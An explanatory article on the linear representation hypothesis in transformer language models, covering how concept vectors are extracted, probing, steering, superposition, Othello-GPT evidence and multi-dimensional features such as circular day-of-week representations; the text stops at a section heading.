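# Linear concept directions in language models and whether they add

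## How concept vectors are taken from a transformer

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Nearly all current ones are transformers, which turn each piece of the text into a long list of numbers and revise that list in dozens of steps. Interpretability research tries to work out what these numbers represent. Much of it starts from the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a concept such as happiness or dog corresponds to a direction in the space of these lists, and that any one list is roughly a sum of such directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that 447 new papers used the phrase in 2025, up from two in 2022.

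The hypothesis predicts that concepts combine by addition and that a narrow concept (dog) contains the broader one (animal) as a part. Anyone with access to a model's internal values can test these predictions, but they first need a vector for each concept, which they can get in several ways.

### From text to activations

A transformer first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up each token's vector of d numbers in a learned table. The size d stays the same throughout a model. It ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones, and 4,096 is common for models with about eight billion parameters.

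Each token's vector then passes through a stack of layers. A layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens' vectors, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on one token's vector at a time. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes d numbers of its own, and the model adds them to what is already there:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell$$

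Here $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$, and $a_\ell$ and $m_\ell$ are the outputs of attention and the MLP. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of every earlier layer. A layer "reads" the stream by multiplying it by a matrix and "writes" to it by adding the result. What one layer writes stays in the sum unless a later layer subtracts it. An activation is the stream's value for one token at one layer.

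*Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) explains that the stream grows longer as outputs are added to it. Attention and the MLP therefore each work on a normalised copy. The usual method, RMS normalisation, divides the vector by its length (up to a constant) and multiplies each of the d numbers by its own learned factor. The stream itself remains a plain sum, but a layer's input depends on the stream's direction and hardly at all on its length. The effect of adding a vector to the stream therefore depends on how long that vector is relative to the stream.

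After the last layer, the model normalises the activation once more and applies the unembedding, a matrix with one row of d numbers for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying a row by the normalised activation, entry by entry, and adding the products gives that token's score. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

Some newer designs, such as the manifold-constrained hyper-connections introduced in *mHC* (2025), keep several parallel residual streams and mix them between layers. According to *Ablate and Rescue* (2026), most interpretability methods assume a single stream, so they do not carry over directly to these designs.

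### Directions, cosines and what chance produces

A vector has a length and a direction. The length of (3, 4) is the square root of 3² + 4², which is 5. Dividing the vector by its length gives (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1 and the same direction. The dot product of two vectors multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. Dividing the dot product by both lengths gives the cosine similarity, here 24/25 = 0.96. A cosine of 1 means the vectors have the same direction, 0 means they are perpendicular, and −1 means they have opposite directions.

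In thousands of dimensions, random vectors almost never point in similar directions, so even a small cosine between two vectors can be meaningful. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (Kopteva, 2026) derives the typical size of the cosine between random vectors. If two random vectors have length 1 and we rotate the coordinates so that the first is (1, 0, …, 0), their cosine is the first entry of the second vector. The squares of that vector's d entries add up to 1 and all have the same average, so each averages 1/d. The typical size of the cosine is therefore $1/\sqrt{d}$, with positive and negative values equally likely. For d = 4,096, that is 1/64, or about 0.016. About 99.7% of random pairs have a cosine within three times this size of zero, so a cosine above 0.05 in magnitude would be very rare between random directions.

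Vectors from a real model often have cosines above 0.05 because they are not random directions. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (Zeng, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) reports an average cosine of 0.75 between random pairs of text activations in the middle layers of one model with d = 4,096. Activations there share a large common component whatever the text is about. Subtracting one mean from another cancels that component, but the cosines between the resulting concept vectors still vary much more than those between random directions. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports cosines among the vectors for 500 varied concept words in Gemma 3 27B, where d is 5,376. The average was 0.032, but the standard deviation was 0.281, about twenty times the random value of 0.014. A cosine of 0.2 would therefore be ordinary for two concepts in that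 set, even though it is far outside the range that random directions produce.

### Difference in means

The simplest way to get a concept vector is to collect texts that express the concept and a contrast set that does not, run the model on both, and subtract one average activation from the other:

$$v = \text{mean}(h \text{ on concept texts}) - \text{mean}(h \text{ on contrast texts})$$

Suppose a model's activations have only two dimensions. Three happy stories give the activations (5, 3), (6, 4) and (7, 5), with mean (6, 4). Three sad stories give (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 2), with mean (2, 1). Subtracting the sad mean from the happy mean gives (4, 3), which has length 5 and direction (0.8, 0.6).

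The two means are nearly parallel, with a cosine of 0.99, so comparing them directly would suggest that the model represents happy and sad stories almost identically. Subtracting one mean from the other isolates what differs and removes any shared offset. For example, adding 10 to every number in all six activations leaves the difference at (4, 3). A different contrast set, such as angry stories, would generally have given a different vector for the same happy stories.

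In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors for 171 emotion words from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each emotion, spread over 100 topics. For every story they averaged the activations from the 50th token onward, by which point the emotion should be apparent. The vector for an emotion was the mean over its stories minus the mean across all the emotions. They then removed the main directions in which activations vary on emotionally neutral text, because the raw vectors sometimes responded to things unrelated to emotion. As a quick check, they passed the finished vectors through the unembedding and found that the vector for "desperate" raised the scores of the tokens "desperate", "urgent" and "bankrupt".

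It takes more texts to get a stable concept vector than to get one that sorts new texts well. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, built vectors for 1,036 pairs of a concept and its opposite in models of eight to nine billion parameters. With eight stories on each side, a vector typically ranked a new story about the concept above one about its opposite 81 to 93% of the time, depending on the model. But two vectors for the same concept, built from separate sets of eight stories, had a cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47. The cosine rose to between 0.91 and 0.93 with 128 stories on each side, and passed 0.99 with 500.

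If the errors in two concept vectors are independent and point in random directions, noise shrinks the cosine between the vectors by about the same factor as it shrinks the agreement between repeat measurements of the same concept. Two concepts with a true cosine of 0.6 would then have a measured cosine of about 0.27 when each vector comes from eight stories, so a low cosine between dog and animal could result from using too few texts.

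### Linear probes

Researchers fit a linear probe to labelled examples instead of computing averages. The probe computes a score $w \cdot h + b$, where $w$ is a vector of d weights and $b$ is a constant. Fitting adjusts $w$ and $b$ so that the scores match the labels as well as possible. The researchers then test the probe on examples that were not used to fit it.

The difference in means can also classify stories, without any fitting. In the two-dimensional example, the dot product with (0.8, 0.6) is 7.2 for the average happy story and 2.2 for the average sad one. A new story at (5, 2) scores 5.2, slightly above the midpoint of 4.7, so it is classified as happy. A fitted probe usually has somewhat different weights, because it gains accuracy by avoiding directions in which the activations vary for unrelated reasons.

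A probe's good score shows that the activations contain a signal correlated with the label, but the correlation may be accidental. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that control robots, gives the example of a probe for the height of whichever object the command names. If the command usually names a red mug, the probe may have learned only the height of the red mug. Changing the command to name a blue bowl, without changing the scene, would reveal this because the probe would still output the mug's height.

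*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) gives a further, mathematical reason not to treat probe weights as a difference of activations. If the probe's weights in the earlier example are (0.8, 0.6), the probe points the same way as the concept vector (4, 3). Doubling the first coordinate of every activation changes the concept vector to (8, 3). For every story to get the same score as before, the probe's first weight must halve, so the probe becomes (0.4, 0.6). The cosine between the two drops from 1 to 0.81, although only the units of one coordinate have changed.

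### Steering

Steering goes in the other direction, from vector to behaviour. While the model runs, the researcher adds a multiple of the concept vector to the residual stream at a chosen layer:

$$h' = h + \alpha \hat{v}$$

where $\hat{v}$ is the concept vector scaled to length 1 and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Adding 2 units of (0.8, 0.6) to the story at (5, 2) moves it to (6.6, 3.2), and its score rises from 5.2 to 7.2, the level of the average happy story. Every later layer now computes with the altered stream.

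Because of normalisation, the same $\alpha$ can have a large effect in one layer and a small one in another. Scherbakov and colleagues therefore express strength as a fraction of the stream's average length at each layer, and try 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5. If the strength is too high, the model produces nonsense.

Sofroniew and colleagues used steering to test whether their emotion vectors affect the model's behaviour. They had Claude choose between pairs of activities and summarised the choices as Elo ratings, the rating system used in chess. Adding the "blissful" vector at the tokens describing an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. Such averages can hide variation. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied 36 behaviours and found that the effect of steering varies from one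 input to the next and is unreliable for many of the behaviours.

### Sparse autoencoders

All the methods so far need someone to name the concept first. A sparse autoencoder does not. It is a separate small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of vectors, using only a few at a time:

$$h \approx b + z_1 a_1 + z_2 a_2 + \dots + z_M a_M$$

The vectors $a_1$ to $a_M$ are the same for every text, and $M$ is usually much larger than d. The strengths $z_i$ change from token to token, and nearly all of them are zero. Training reduces both the difference between the rebuilt activation and the real one and how much of the dictionary the network uses to rebuild it. A person or another model then proposes a label for each vector based on the texts where its strength is highest.

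Bricken, Templeton and colleagues extracted a large set of interpretable features from a one-layer transformer this way in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). By the following summer, Anthropic had trained a dictionary with 13 million features, including some for individual neighbourhoods of San Francisco, according to its *Circuits Updates* (2024). It is less certain that the model itself uses the dictionary vectors, and Scherbakov and colleagues chose differences in means partly because of evidence that it often does not. The method also assumes addition, since it reconstructs activations as sums of dictionary vectors. A good reconstruction shows that these sums can approximate the activations, but not that the model composes concepts by adding them.

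### Four claims under one word

People who say that a model represents a concept linearly may mean any of these:

- A linear probe can read the concept from activations.
- Adding a vector to activations makes the model produce the concept.
- An activation is a sum of concept vectors, each scaled by how strongly its concept is present.
- One dimension is enough for each concept.

Researchers disagree about which claim the term "linear representation hypothesis" should refer to, and Yao and colleagues conclude that it covers a family of claims. Evidence for one of these claims does not necessarily support another.

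A probe can read a concept even when changing that concept moves activations in different directions. Suppose that making one sad story happy moves its activation from (1, 0) to (5, 3), and making another happy moves it from (2, 1) to (6, −2). A probe that checks whether the first number exceeds 4 classifies all four activations correctly. But the two changes are (4, 3) and (4, −3), with a cosine of only 0.28, so no single vector describes the step from sad to happy. In *Do vision models know that three is three?*, a study of image models, Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026) also distinguish a shared direction from strict addition, which requires every step to have the same length as well as the same direction.

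Concepts stored as a sum of vectors may still be hard to read. A model that adds up more concept vectors than it has dimensions cannot keep them all perpendicular, so a probe for one concept picks up some of the others. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) therefore treats linear storage (concepts are added as vectors) and linear access (a linear probe can read them) as separate assumptions. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) describes tasks that a model performs when a vector is added to its residual stream, even though applying the model's unembedding to the stream does not reveal them.

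The claim that each concept has one dimension is the easiest to confuse with the claim that concepts add, because an influential early definition combined the two. Chris Olah, writing in Anthropic's updates, separated them and used "linear" only for concepts that combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling. Under his definition, a concept could fill a plane, as the days of the week might if they lay on a circle, and still add to other concepts.

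Whether the vector for dog should resemble the vector for animal depends on whether activations are sums of concept vectors. If the activation for every dog text contains an animal vector plus something specific to dogs, averaging over dog texts keeps the animal vector, unless the contrast set cancels it. Being able to read both concepts with a probe, or produce them with a pair of vectors, would not imply that the two vectors resemble each other.

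## The view that concepts are directions and activations are their sums

The idea that concepts add up as vectors is older than the transformer and comes from word embeddings, tables that give each word one vector regardless of context. In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) found that in the tables learned by early neural language models, a single vector offset characterises each relation between words. For example, the offset from "man" to "woman" is roughly the same as the offset from "king" to "queen", so king − man + woman is very close to "queen".

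Additive concepts would produce this pattern. Suppose "king" is the sum of vectors for person, royal and male, "man" is person plus male, and "woman" is person plus female. Then

$$\text{king} - \text{man} + \text{woman} = \text{person} + \text{royal} + \text{female} = \text{queen}$$

Researchers turned this into a test. Given "a is to b as c is to what?", they compute b − a + c and choose the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the result. GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, scored 75% on one such test. Lee and colleagues recount that it scored under 30% on BATS, a larger test covering 40 relations with 50 word pairs each. The method therefore works less often than the famous examples suggest.

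Despite the low score, the vectors encode many relations that a single pair's offset misses. *Bigger analogy test set (State of the art)*, a results page of the Association for Computational Linguistics, notes that methods that learn a relation from a whole set of word pairs do considerably better than methods that use one pair at a time.

### Why a network might use directions

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gave the modern version of the view. In the paper, a "feature" is a property of the input that a network represents, whether or not people have a name for it. An activation is then a sum of feature directions, each scaled by its feature's strength. Sparse autoencoders assume the same form.

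Features can be complicated. Recognising sarcasm, for example, may take many layers of non-linear computation. Only the last step, from the strengths of the features to the activation, has to be linear.

They expect this format mainly because most of a transformer's computation consists of multiplying vectors by matrices. A neuron in an MLP takes the dot product of its input with a list of weights, then applies a simple non-linear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If "this text is French" has its own direction, a neuron with weights along that direction can detect it in one step. If the model instead stored the same fact as the product of two coordinates, an earlier layer would have to compute the product before the neuron could use it.

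A layer can write a concept as easily as it can read one. A neuron responds more strongly the better its input matches a template, and the layer adds a fixed vector to the residual stream in proportion to that response. Representing concepts as directions may also help a model generalise. A layer that has learned to use the French direction on news articles can apply the same weights to a French poem if the direction is the same in both.

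These arguments are about convenience. Elhage and colleagues accept that a network with several layers can build non-linear representations and read them back, but they expect this to be generally inefficient. A large model might still do it for some concepts, so these arguments give a reason to look for directions but don't guarantee that each concept has one.

### How features share dimensions

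One objection is that a model with 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 perpendicular directions, and language surely involves more concepts than that. The proposed answer is superposition, the idea that a network can store more features than it has dimensions if few of them are active at once.

Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in a very small network. Its input is a list of feature strengths x, most of them zero. The network compresses the list into fewer numbers and then tries to rebuild it:

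$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^T h + b)$$

Training adjusts W and b to make the squared error between x and x′ small. The smallest interesting case has two features and a single number to store them in. The network could give that number to one feature and drop the other, which corresponds to W = [1, 0]. Or it could use W = [1, −1] and store the difference between the two strengths. With b = 0, the second option gives these results:

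| Feature strengths | Stored number | Rebuilt strengths |
|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0) | 0.8 | (0.8, 0) |
| (0, 0.6) | −0.6 | (0, 0.6) |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.2 | (0.2, 0) |

When only one feature is active, the network recovers it perfectly. This requires the ReLU, because without it the output for the first row would be (0.8, −0.8). When both are active, they partly cancel, and the network gets both wrong.

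Whether sharing a dimension is worthwhile depends on how often both features are active at once. Suppose each feature is active with probability p, independently of the other, and an active feature's strength is uniform between 0 and 1. If a network drops the second feature, its best option is to always output that feature's average, p/2, which gives an expected squared error of p/3 − p²/4. If the network shares the dimension, it makes errors only when both features are active, which happens with probability p², and both rebuilt values are then off by the smaller of the two strengths. The square of the smaller strength averages 1/6, so the expected squared error over both features is p² × 2/6 = p²/3.

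Sharing gives a lower error whenever p is below 4/7. If each feature is active a tenth of the time, the error is 0.003 with sharing and 0.031 without. If both features are always active, the error with sharing is four times as large as without.

Trained networks behaved in line with this kind of calculation, and switched abruptly from one solution to the other as features became rarer. With five features and two dimensions, the network stored only the two most important features when all of them were usually active. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon have a cosine of 0.31, so an active feature makes its neighbours look slightly active, and a small negative b can remove this effect. A network without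 the ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions.

*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) uses the same toy model with many more features. It distinguishes partial representation, where features overlap but the network still leaves some out, from full representation, where the network stores them all.

Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. One difference is that features in the calculation above occur independently, and overlap between their vectors is a drawback of fitting them into the same space. Parent concepts and subconcepts are not independent, since every dog, for example, is an animal. The toy model explains how unrelated concepts can share a space, but it does not by itself explain why related concepts would have similar vectors.

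### How many concepts a layer can store and read

Toy networks show that superposition is possible, but not how many features a model can store this way. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, February 2026) gives bounds on that number. The paper separates two assumptions, linear storage and linear reading, which lead to different bounds.

Suppose there are m features with strengths $z_1, \dots, z_m$, each between −1 and 1, and at most k of them are non-zero at a time. Call the vector that stores a feature $a_i$ and the probe that reads it $b_i$. The probe's dot product with the activation has to be within some tolerance ε of the true strength. Expanding that dot product gives

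$$b_i \cdot h = z_i\,(b_i \cdot a_i) + \sum_{j \neq i} z_j\,(b_i \cdot a_j)$$

The probe works if $b_i \cdot a_i$ is close to 1 and the interference from other features, the sum on the right, stays small.

The simplest design uses the same vector to store and to read each feature, and picks these vectors at random. If no two of them have a cosine above μ in magnitude, then k active features can interfere by at most kμ, so μ = ε/k is small enough. Keeping every one of the roughly m²/2 pairs below μ takes more dimensions than the typical random cosine of $1/\sqrt{d}$ suggests, but only by a factor that grows with the logarithm of m. The calculation in the paper shows that

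$$d = \frac{4k^2 \ln m}{\varepsilon^2}$$

dimensions are about enough.

A tolerance of 0.5 is just enough to tell a fully present feature from an absent one. At that tolerance, the formula gives about 3,540 dimensions for a million features with four active at a time, which fits within 4,096. Raising the total to a billion features increases the requirement only to about 5,310, but keeping a million features and having eight active at a time increases it to about 14,150. The number of features active at once is therefore a far tighter constraint than the total number the model represents.

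The guarantee is limited to four concepts at a time, which seems low for a sentence, because it covers every combination, including those where all the interference has the same sign. If the signs are random, interference mostly cancels and its typical size is $\sqrt{k/d}$. A hundred active features in 4,096 dimensions would disturb a probe by about 0.16. Any one probe would almost always be right, but among a million absent features, roughly 700 would still cross the 0.5 threshold by chance.

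A cleverer arrangement of vectors cannot do much better in the worst case. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng prove that linear reading always needs a number of dimensions that grows at least as fast as

$$\frac{k^2}{\log k}\,\log\frac{m}{k}$$

The proof uses the table of all dot products between probes and feature vectors. In d dimensions, this table has rank at most d. A table with ones on its diagonal and only tiny numbers elsewhere has a high rank, so if d is too small, some entries off the diagonal must be large. There are enough of these that some probe receives substantial interference from k features at once, all with the same sign. Adding a constant and a ReLU to the probe does not avoid the problem.

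Linear storage alone needs far fewer dimensions. A known result in signal processing is that roughly a constant times $k \log(m/k)$ dimensions are enough for a non-linear method to recover the strengths exactly. The method searches for the smallest set of strengths that reproduces the activation. Doubling the number of active features, $k$, then roughly doubles the dimensions needed instead of quadrupling them.

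The same analysis distinguishes the vector used to store a concept from the vector used to read it. Suppose a model stores "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.6, 0.8), which have a cosine of 0.6. The probes (1, −0.75) for cat and (0, 1.25) for happy still recover both concepts perfectly because each probe is perpendicular to the other concept's storage vector. For example, an activation with two units of cat and one of happy is (2.6, 0.8), and the probes return 2 and 1.

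The paper takes this to an extreme by adding one large common vector to the storage vector of every feature. All the storage vectors then point in nearly the same direction, but suitable probes can still tell the features apart. So the storage vectors for dog and animal can have almost any cosine between them and still be linearly readable. But if all the storage and probe vectors have length close to 1 and the probes are very accurate, each feature's storage and probe vectors nearly coincide, and the vectors of different features are nearly perpendicular.

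### An argument from next-token prediction

A separate argument, from *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024), is that learning to predict the next token with a softmax pushes models towards representing concepts linearly, whatever the architecture below the softmax.

Let $f(x)$ be the final activation for a context x, and $g(y)$ the row of the unembedding for token y. The softmax makes the probability of y proportional to $e^{f(x) \cdot g(y)}$. In the ratio of two probabilities the common denominator cancels, which leaves

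$$\ln \frac{P(\text{queen} \mid x)}{P(\text{king} \mid x)} = f(x) \cdot \big(g(\text{queen}) - g(\text{king})\big)$$

Suppose that whenever a context leaves gender open, the odds of the female word to the male word are the same, say 2 to 3, whatever the other concepts are. In every such context, $f(x)$ then has a dot product of log(2/3), or about −0.41, with both the step from "king" to "queen" and the step from "man" to "woman". The two steps can therefore differ only by a vector at right angles to $f(x)$ in all these contexts, which would explain the word analogies.

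The odds are not constant in real text. "Woman" is more likely relative to "man" in a sentence about nurses than in one about soldiers. Jiang and colleagues consider requiring constant odds too strict, and give another argument for contexts that determine which of the two words fits.

After a context that makes the next word female, the model should give "king" almost no probability compared with "queen". The dot product of $f(x)$ with the step from "king" to "queen" must then be large and positive, and after a context that makes the word male, large and negative. Call the two activations $w_1$ and $w_0$, and the step v. The part of the training loss that concerns them is roughly

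$$e^{-w_1 \cdot v} + e^{w_0 \cdot v}$$

Gradient descent, the standard training method, lowers this loss by repeatedly adding a multiple of $w_1$ to v and subtracting a multiple of $w_0$. It changes the step from "man" to "woman" in the same way, using the same two vectors. Both steps keep growing because the loss never quite reaches zero, and their starting values matter less and less. Jiang and colleagues prove that the cosine between the two steps approaches 1.

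If training also adjusts $w_1$ and $w_0$, and all the vectors start out perpendicular and equally long, the difference $w_1 - w_0$ ends up pointing the same way. A single direction would then represent gender in both the final activations and the unembedding.

The argument needs several assumptions:

- Every concept is either present or absent.
- Each token corresponds to exactly one combination of concepts, and in the main results every combination has a token.
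- A context affects the next token only through the concepts that it settles.
- The proof about gradient descent covers one concept at a time, with a simplified loss and unlimited training.

The requirement that every combination have a token fails for a concept and its parent. For example, no word stands for something that is a dog but not an animal. Lee and colleagues add that the theory applies only to the last layer, because the softmax formula describes only the activation that the unembedding multiplies. Researchers usually take concept vectors from middle layers.

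Jiang and colleagues tested the theory on artificial data with three to seven concepts and randomly chosen dependencies between them. In the unembedding, steps for the same concept had average cosines between 0.97 and 1.00 even though the odds were not constant, which favours the explanation from gradient descent. Steps for different concepts were nearly perpendicular. Steps also remained reasonably linear when the researchers left out some combinations of concepts or used fewer dimensions than concepts. The result for missing combinations makes linear directions more plausible for dog and animal than the proofs suggest, since nothing can be a dog without being an animal.

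They then examined the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model, using 27 concepts defined by word pairs. In line with the theory, steps for the same concept were partly aligned and steps for different concepts were almost perpendicular. The difference between activations for the same sentences in French and Spanish was closer in direction to the French–Spanish step between words than to the steps for unrelated concepts. But the cosines were clearly lower than in the artificial data. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the complexity of natural language and also suggest that an abstract concept may need more than one dimension.

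### A board game and the choice of concept

The best-known evidence from a trained transformer comes from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move flips any of the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a model, Othello-GPT, that learned to produce legal moves from lists of earlier moves. Its training data did not include the rules or describe the board. Non-linear probes could recover the position of the discs from the model's activations, but linear probes did poorly, which looked like a counterexample to the linear view.

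Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) showed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that the linear probes had been trained to detect the wrong concept. The model has eight layers, and each of its activations is a vector of 512 numbers. The researchers trained new linear probes on 3.5 million games to classify each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move, and tested them on 1,000 other games.

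| Probe | Lowest accuracy at any layer | Highest accuracy at any layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: black, white or empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
| Non-linear: black, white or empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Linear: mine, yours or empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |

Always guessing the most common state of each square at that point in the game gives 61.8% accuracy, and a linear probe on an untrained model reaches at most 37%.

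Colour is hard to read linearly because the two players alternate. Suppose one coordinate is +1 when a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 when it belongs to the opponent. A black disc gives +1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. If another coordinate records whose turn it is, the disc's colour is the product of the two, which a non-linear probe can compute but a linear one can't. About half the squares are empty when averaged over a game, so a probe that recognised empty squares perfectly and guessed the colour of every disc would score roughly 75%, close to what the linear colour probes achieved.

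The directions also control what the model does. Nanda and colleagues added vectors to the residual stream to change the owner of one disc in each of 1,000 positions. They compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Adding the vectors reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. The earlier method, which repeatedly adjusted the activations using a non-linear probe, left 0.12. To erase a disc, they added the "empty" direction, which reduced the average from 2.73 to 0.02.

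These edits are unusually good evidence that activations are sums of concept vectors. An activation in this model encodes the state of 64 squares at once, and the legal moves depend on many of them. If adding the vector for one square had disturbed the others, the model's list of legal moves would have been wrong.

Nanda and colleagues traced the origin of the "empty" direction. Each input token names the square that a player has just filled, and attention heads in the first layer copy this information to later positions. The vector that the best-matching head writes for a move has an average cosine of −0.86 with the "empty" direction for the same square, while random vectors in 512 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04. "Empty" is therefore nearly the opposite of "someone has played here". *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that linear probes for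 "my piece" succeed even in an Othello model with a single layer.

The Othello results also show a weakness in the linear view. The same activations looked non-linear under one description of the board and linear under another, so a researcher who finds a non-linear concept can always suspect that a better description exists. Nanda and colleagues give the example of gravity, which depends on the square of the distance between two objects. If a neuron tracked the squared distance, people could call it a non-linear representation of distance or a linear representation of its square. Without some limit on the search for better descriptions, no result could count against the linear view. The edits help because they test whether the model uses the proposed description to choose its moves.

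### Places, dates and truth

Language models have no known board state to compare with their activations, so researchers have looked for facts about the world that are easy to check. Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), cited by Lee and colleagues, found linear representations of the latitude and longitude of places and the release dates of books in LLaMA-2 and Pythia models. The probes' performance stopped improving about halfway through the layers. The result extends beyond concepts that are simply present or absent to quantities with many possible values, where the strength along a direction follows the size of the quantity.

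In 2022 Burns and colleagues found directions related to truthfulness without using labels marking statements as true or false. Later work cited by Lee and colleagues reports linear representations of truthfulness and honesty in LLaMA-2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Researchers have also reported directions for sentiment, political leaning and refusing requests.

A list of this kind is biased because researchers tend to start with concepts they expect to have a direction. Each success supports the claim that *some* concepts are linear but provides little evidence about concepts nobody has tried.

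### A thousand concepts from stories

Scherbakov and colleagues partly address that problem by using one fixed procedure to produce all 1,036 of their concept vectors. Their concepts come from 148 classes related to AI safety and alignment, such as honesty, leadership styles and habits of explanation. A one- or two-sentence description defines the contrast between each concept and its opposite. Two language models then wrote pairs of stories that share a setting but differ in the concept, in five languages and ten genres. Generating all 2,072,000 stories cost about $500.

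The team used AUROC to measure how well a vector sorts new stories. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen story about the concept scores higher than a randomly chosen story about its opposite, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With 128 stories on each side, the median AUROC across concepts was between 0.985 and 0.997, depending on the model. Vectors from separate halves of the data also point in almost the same direction, with a cosine above 0.99, as long as the stories come from the same sources.

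New sources hardly affected the sorting, but they did change the directions. Scherbakov and colleagues left out one language, genre or author model at a time, built a vector from the rest and compared it with a vector built from the omitted stories alone:

| Omitted group | Median AUROC on that group | Median cosine between the two vectors |
|---|---|---|
| One language | 0.997–0.999 | 0.95–0.96 |
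| One genre | 0.999–1.000 | 0.91–0.92 |
| One author model | 0.993–0.998 | 0.87 |

A cosine of 0.87 is an angle of about 30 degrees, so part of each vector reflects which model wrote the stories, even though both vectors sort the stories almost perfectly. An error this large matters for measuring how similar two different concepts are.

Stories written to express a concept are also easier to sort than ordinary text. The team therefore searched 128,000 conversations with chatbots and 128,000 passages from the web for the texts that scored highest on each concept and each opposite. Another language model checked whether the words that triggered the score expressed the concept. All 1,036 pairs had at least one confirmed example in each of the three model families, and about nine in ten had 64 or more. The vectors can thus find their concepts in natural text, but only 49 to 54% of the top-ranked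 texts passed the check. Scherbakov and colleagues warn that a high score may come from a related concept with a similar direction.

To test steering, they wrote neutral prompts on the theme of each pair and added the vector, or its negative, while the model answered. A judge model gave each answer 0 to 2 points each for expressing the intended concept, for relevance to the prompt and for fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero. At the best layer and strength, the average score was 1.24 for Qwen3-8B, 1.27 for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.18 for Gemma-2-9B. An answer with 1 point for the concept, 1 for relevance and 2 for fluency would score 1.2, so steering typically has a real but imperfect effect. An answer without steering can also express the concept, so the score doesn't measure only what steering adds.

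Stronger steering made the concept more visible and the answers worse. When the added vector was half as long as the average activation, 47% of Qwen's answers became repetitive when steered towards the opposite of a concept, and 17% when steered towards the concept itself. For Gemma, the figures were 2% and 1%. If steering only changed the size of one term in a sum, we might expect adding and subtracting the vector to do similar damage. In Qwen, subtracting it made many more answers repetitive, so the sum describes the effects of moderate changes better than those of large ones.

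## The view that many concepts need circles, curves or subspaces

Honesty can be more or less present in a text, so a single direction suits it. Other concepts, such as the day of the week, take one of several related values. Sunday is as close to Monday as Monday is to Tuesday, but a single direction that orders the days from Monday to Sunday puts those two at opposite ends. A circle can keep the days in order and also place Sunday next to Monday.

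Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) argue in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that models represent some concepts in multi-dimensional subspaces that no set of separate directions properly describes.

### A test for concepts that need several dimensions

Activations that spread over a plane do not show that a concept is two-dimensional, because the plane could contain two one-dimensional concepts. Engels and colleagues therefore ask whether some rotation and shift would split the coordinates into two parts, a and b, in either of these ways:

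- **Independent parts.** Knowing a says nothing about b, so that p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). Latitude and longitude might split like this.
- **Alternating parts.** Some inputs vary only in a while b stays fixed, and the remaining inputs form a separate group. If every breed of dog had its own perpendicular direction, the breeds would split like this, since a text about a poodle leaves the other breeds at zero.

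Real activations rarely fit either description exactly, so the researchers measure how close they come. To measure independence, they try many rotations and record the lowest mutual information between the two parts, which is zero if the parts are independent. To measure alternation, they look for the straight band that contains the most points.

Seven equally spaced points on a circle, one for each day of the week, score poorly on both measures. The coordinates depend on each other, since a day whose first coordinate is 1 must have 0 as its second, and no straight line passes through more than two of the points.

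Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find candidates without choosing the concepts in advance. An autoencoder with only two dictionary vectors for a circle would need both to rebuild most points. Training penalises using both at once, so the autoencoder tends to learn many similar vectors around the circle and use one at a time. They grouped dictionary vectors by cosine similarity, rebuilt activations from one group at a time and applied the two measures. In GPT-2, they found circles for days, months and the years of the 20th century, which ranked 9th, 28th and 15th respectively among 1,000 groups. They also found circles for days and months in Mistral 7B.

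They do not know why they found so few interpretable examples. Such concepts may be rare, most may need more than two dimensions, or the search may miss them.

### Two days after Saturday

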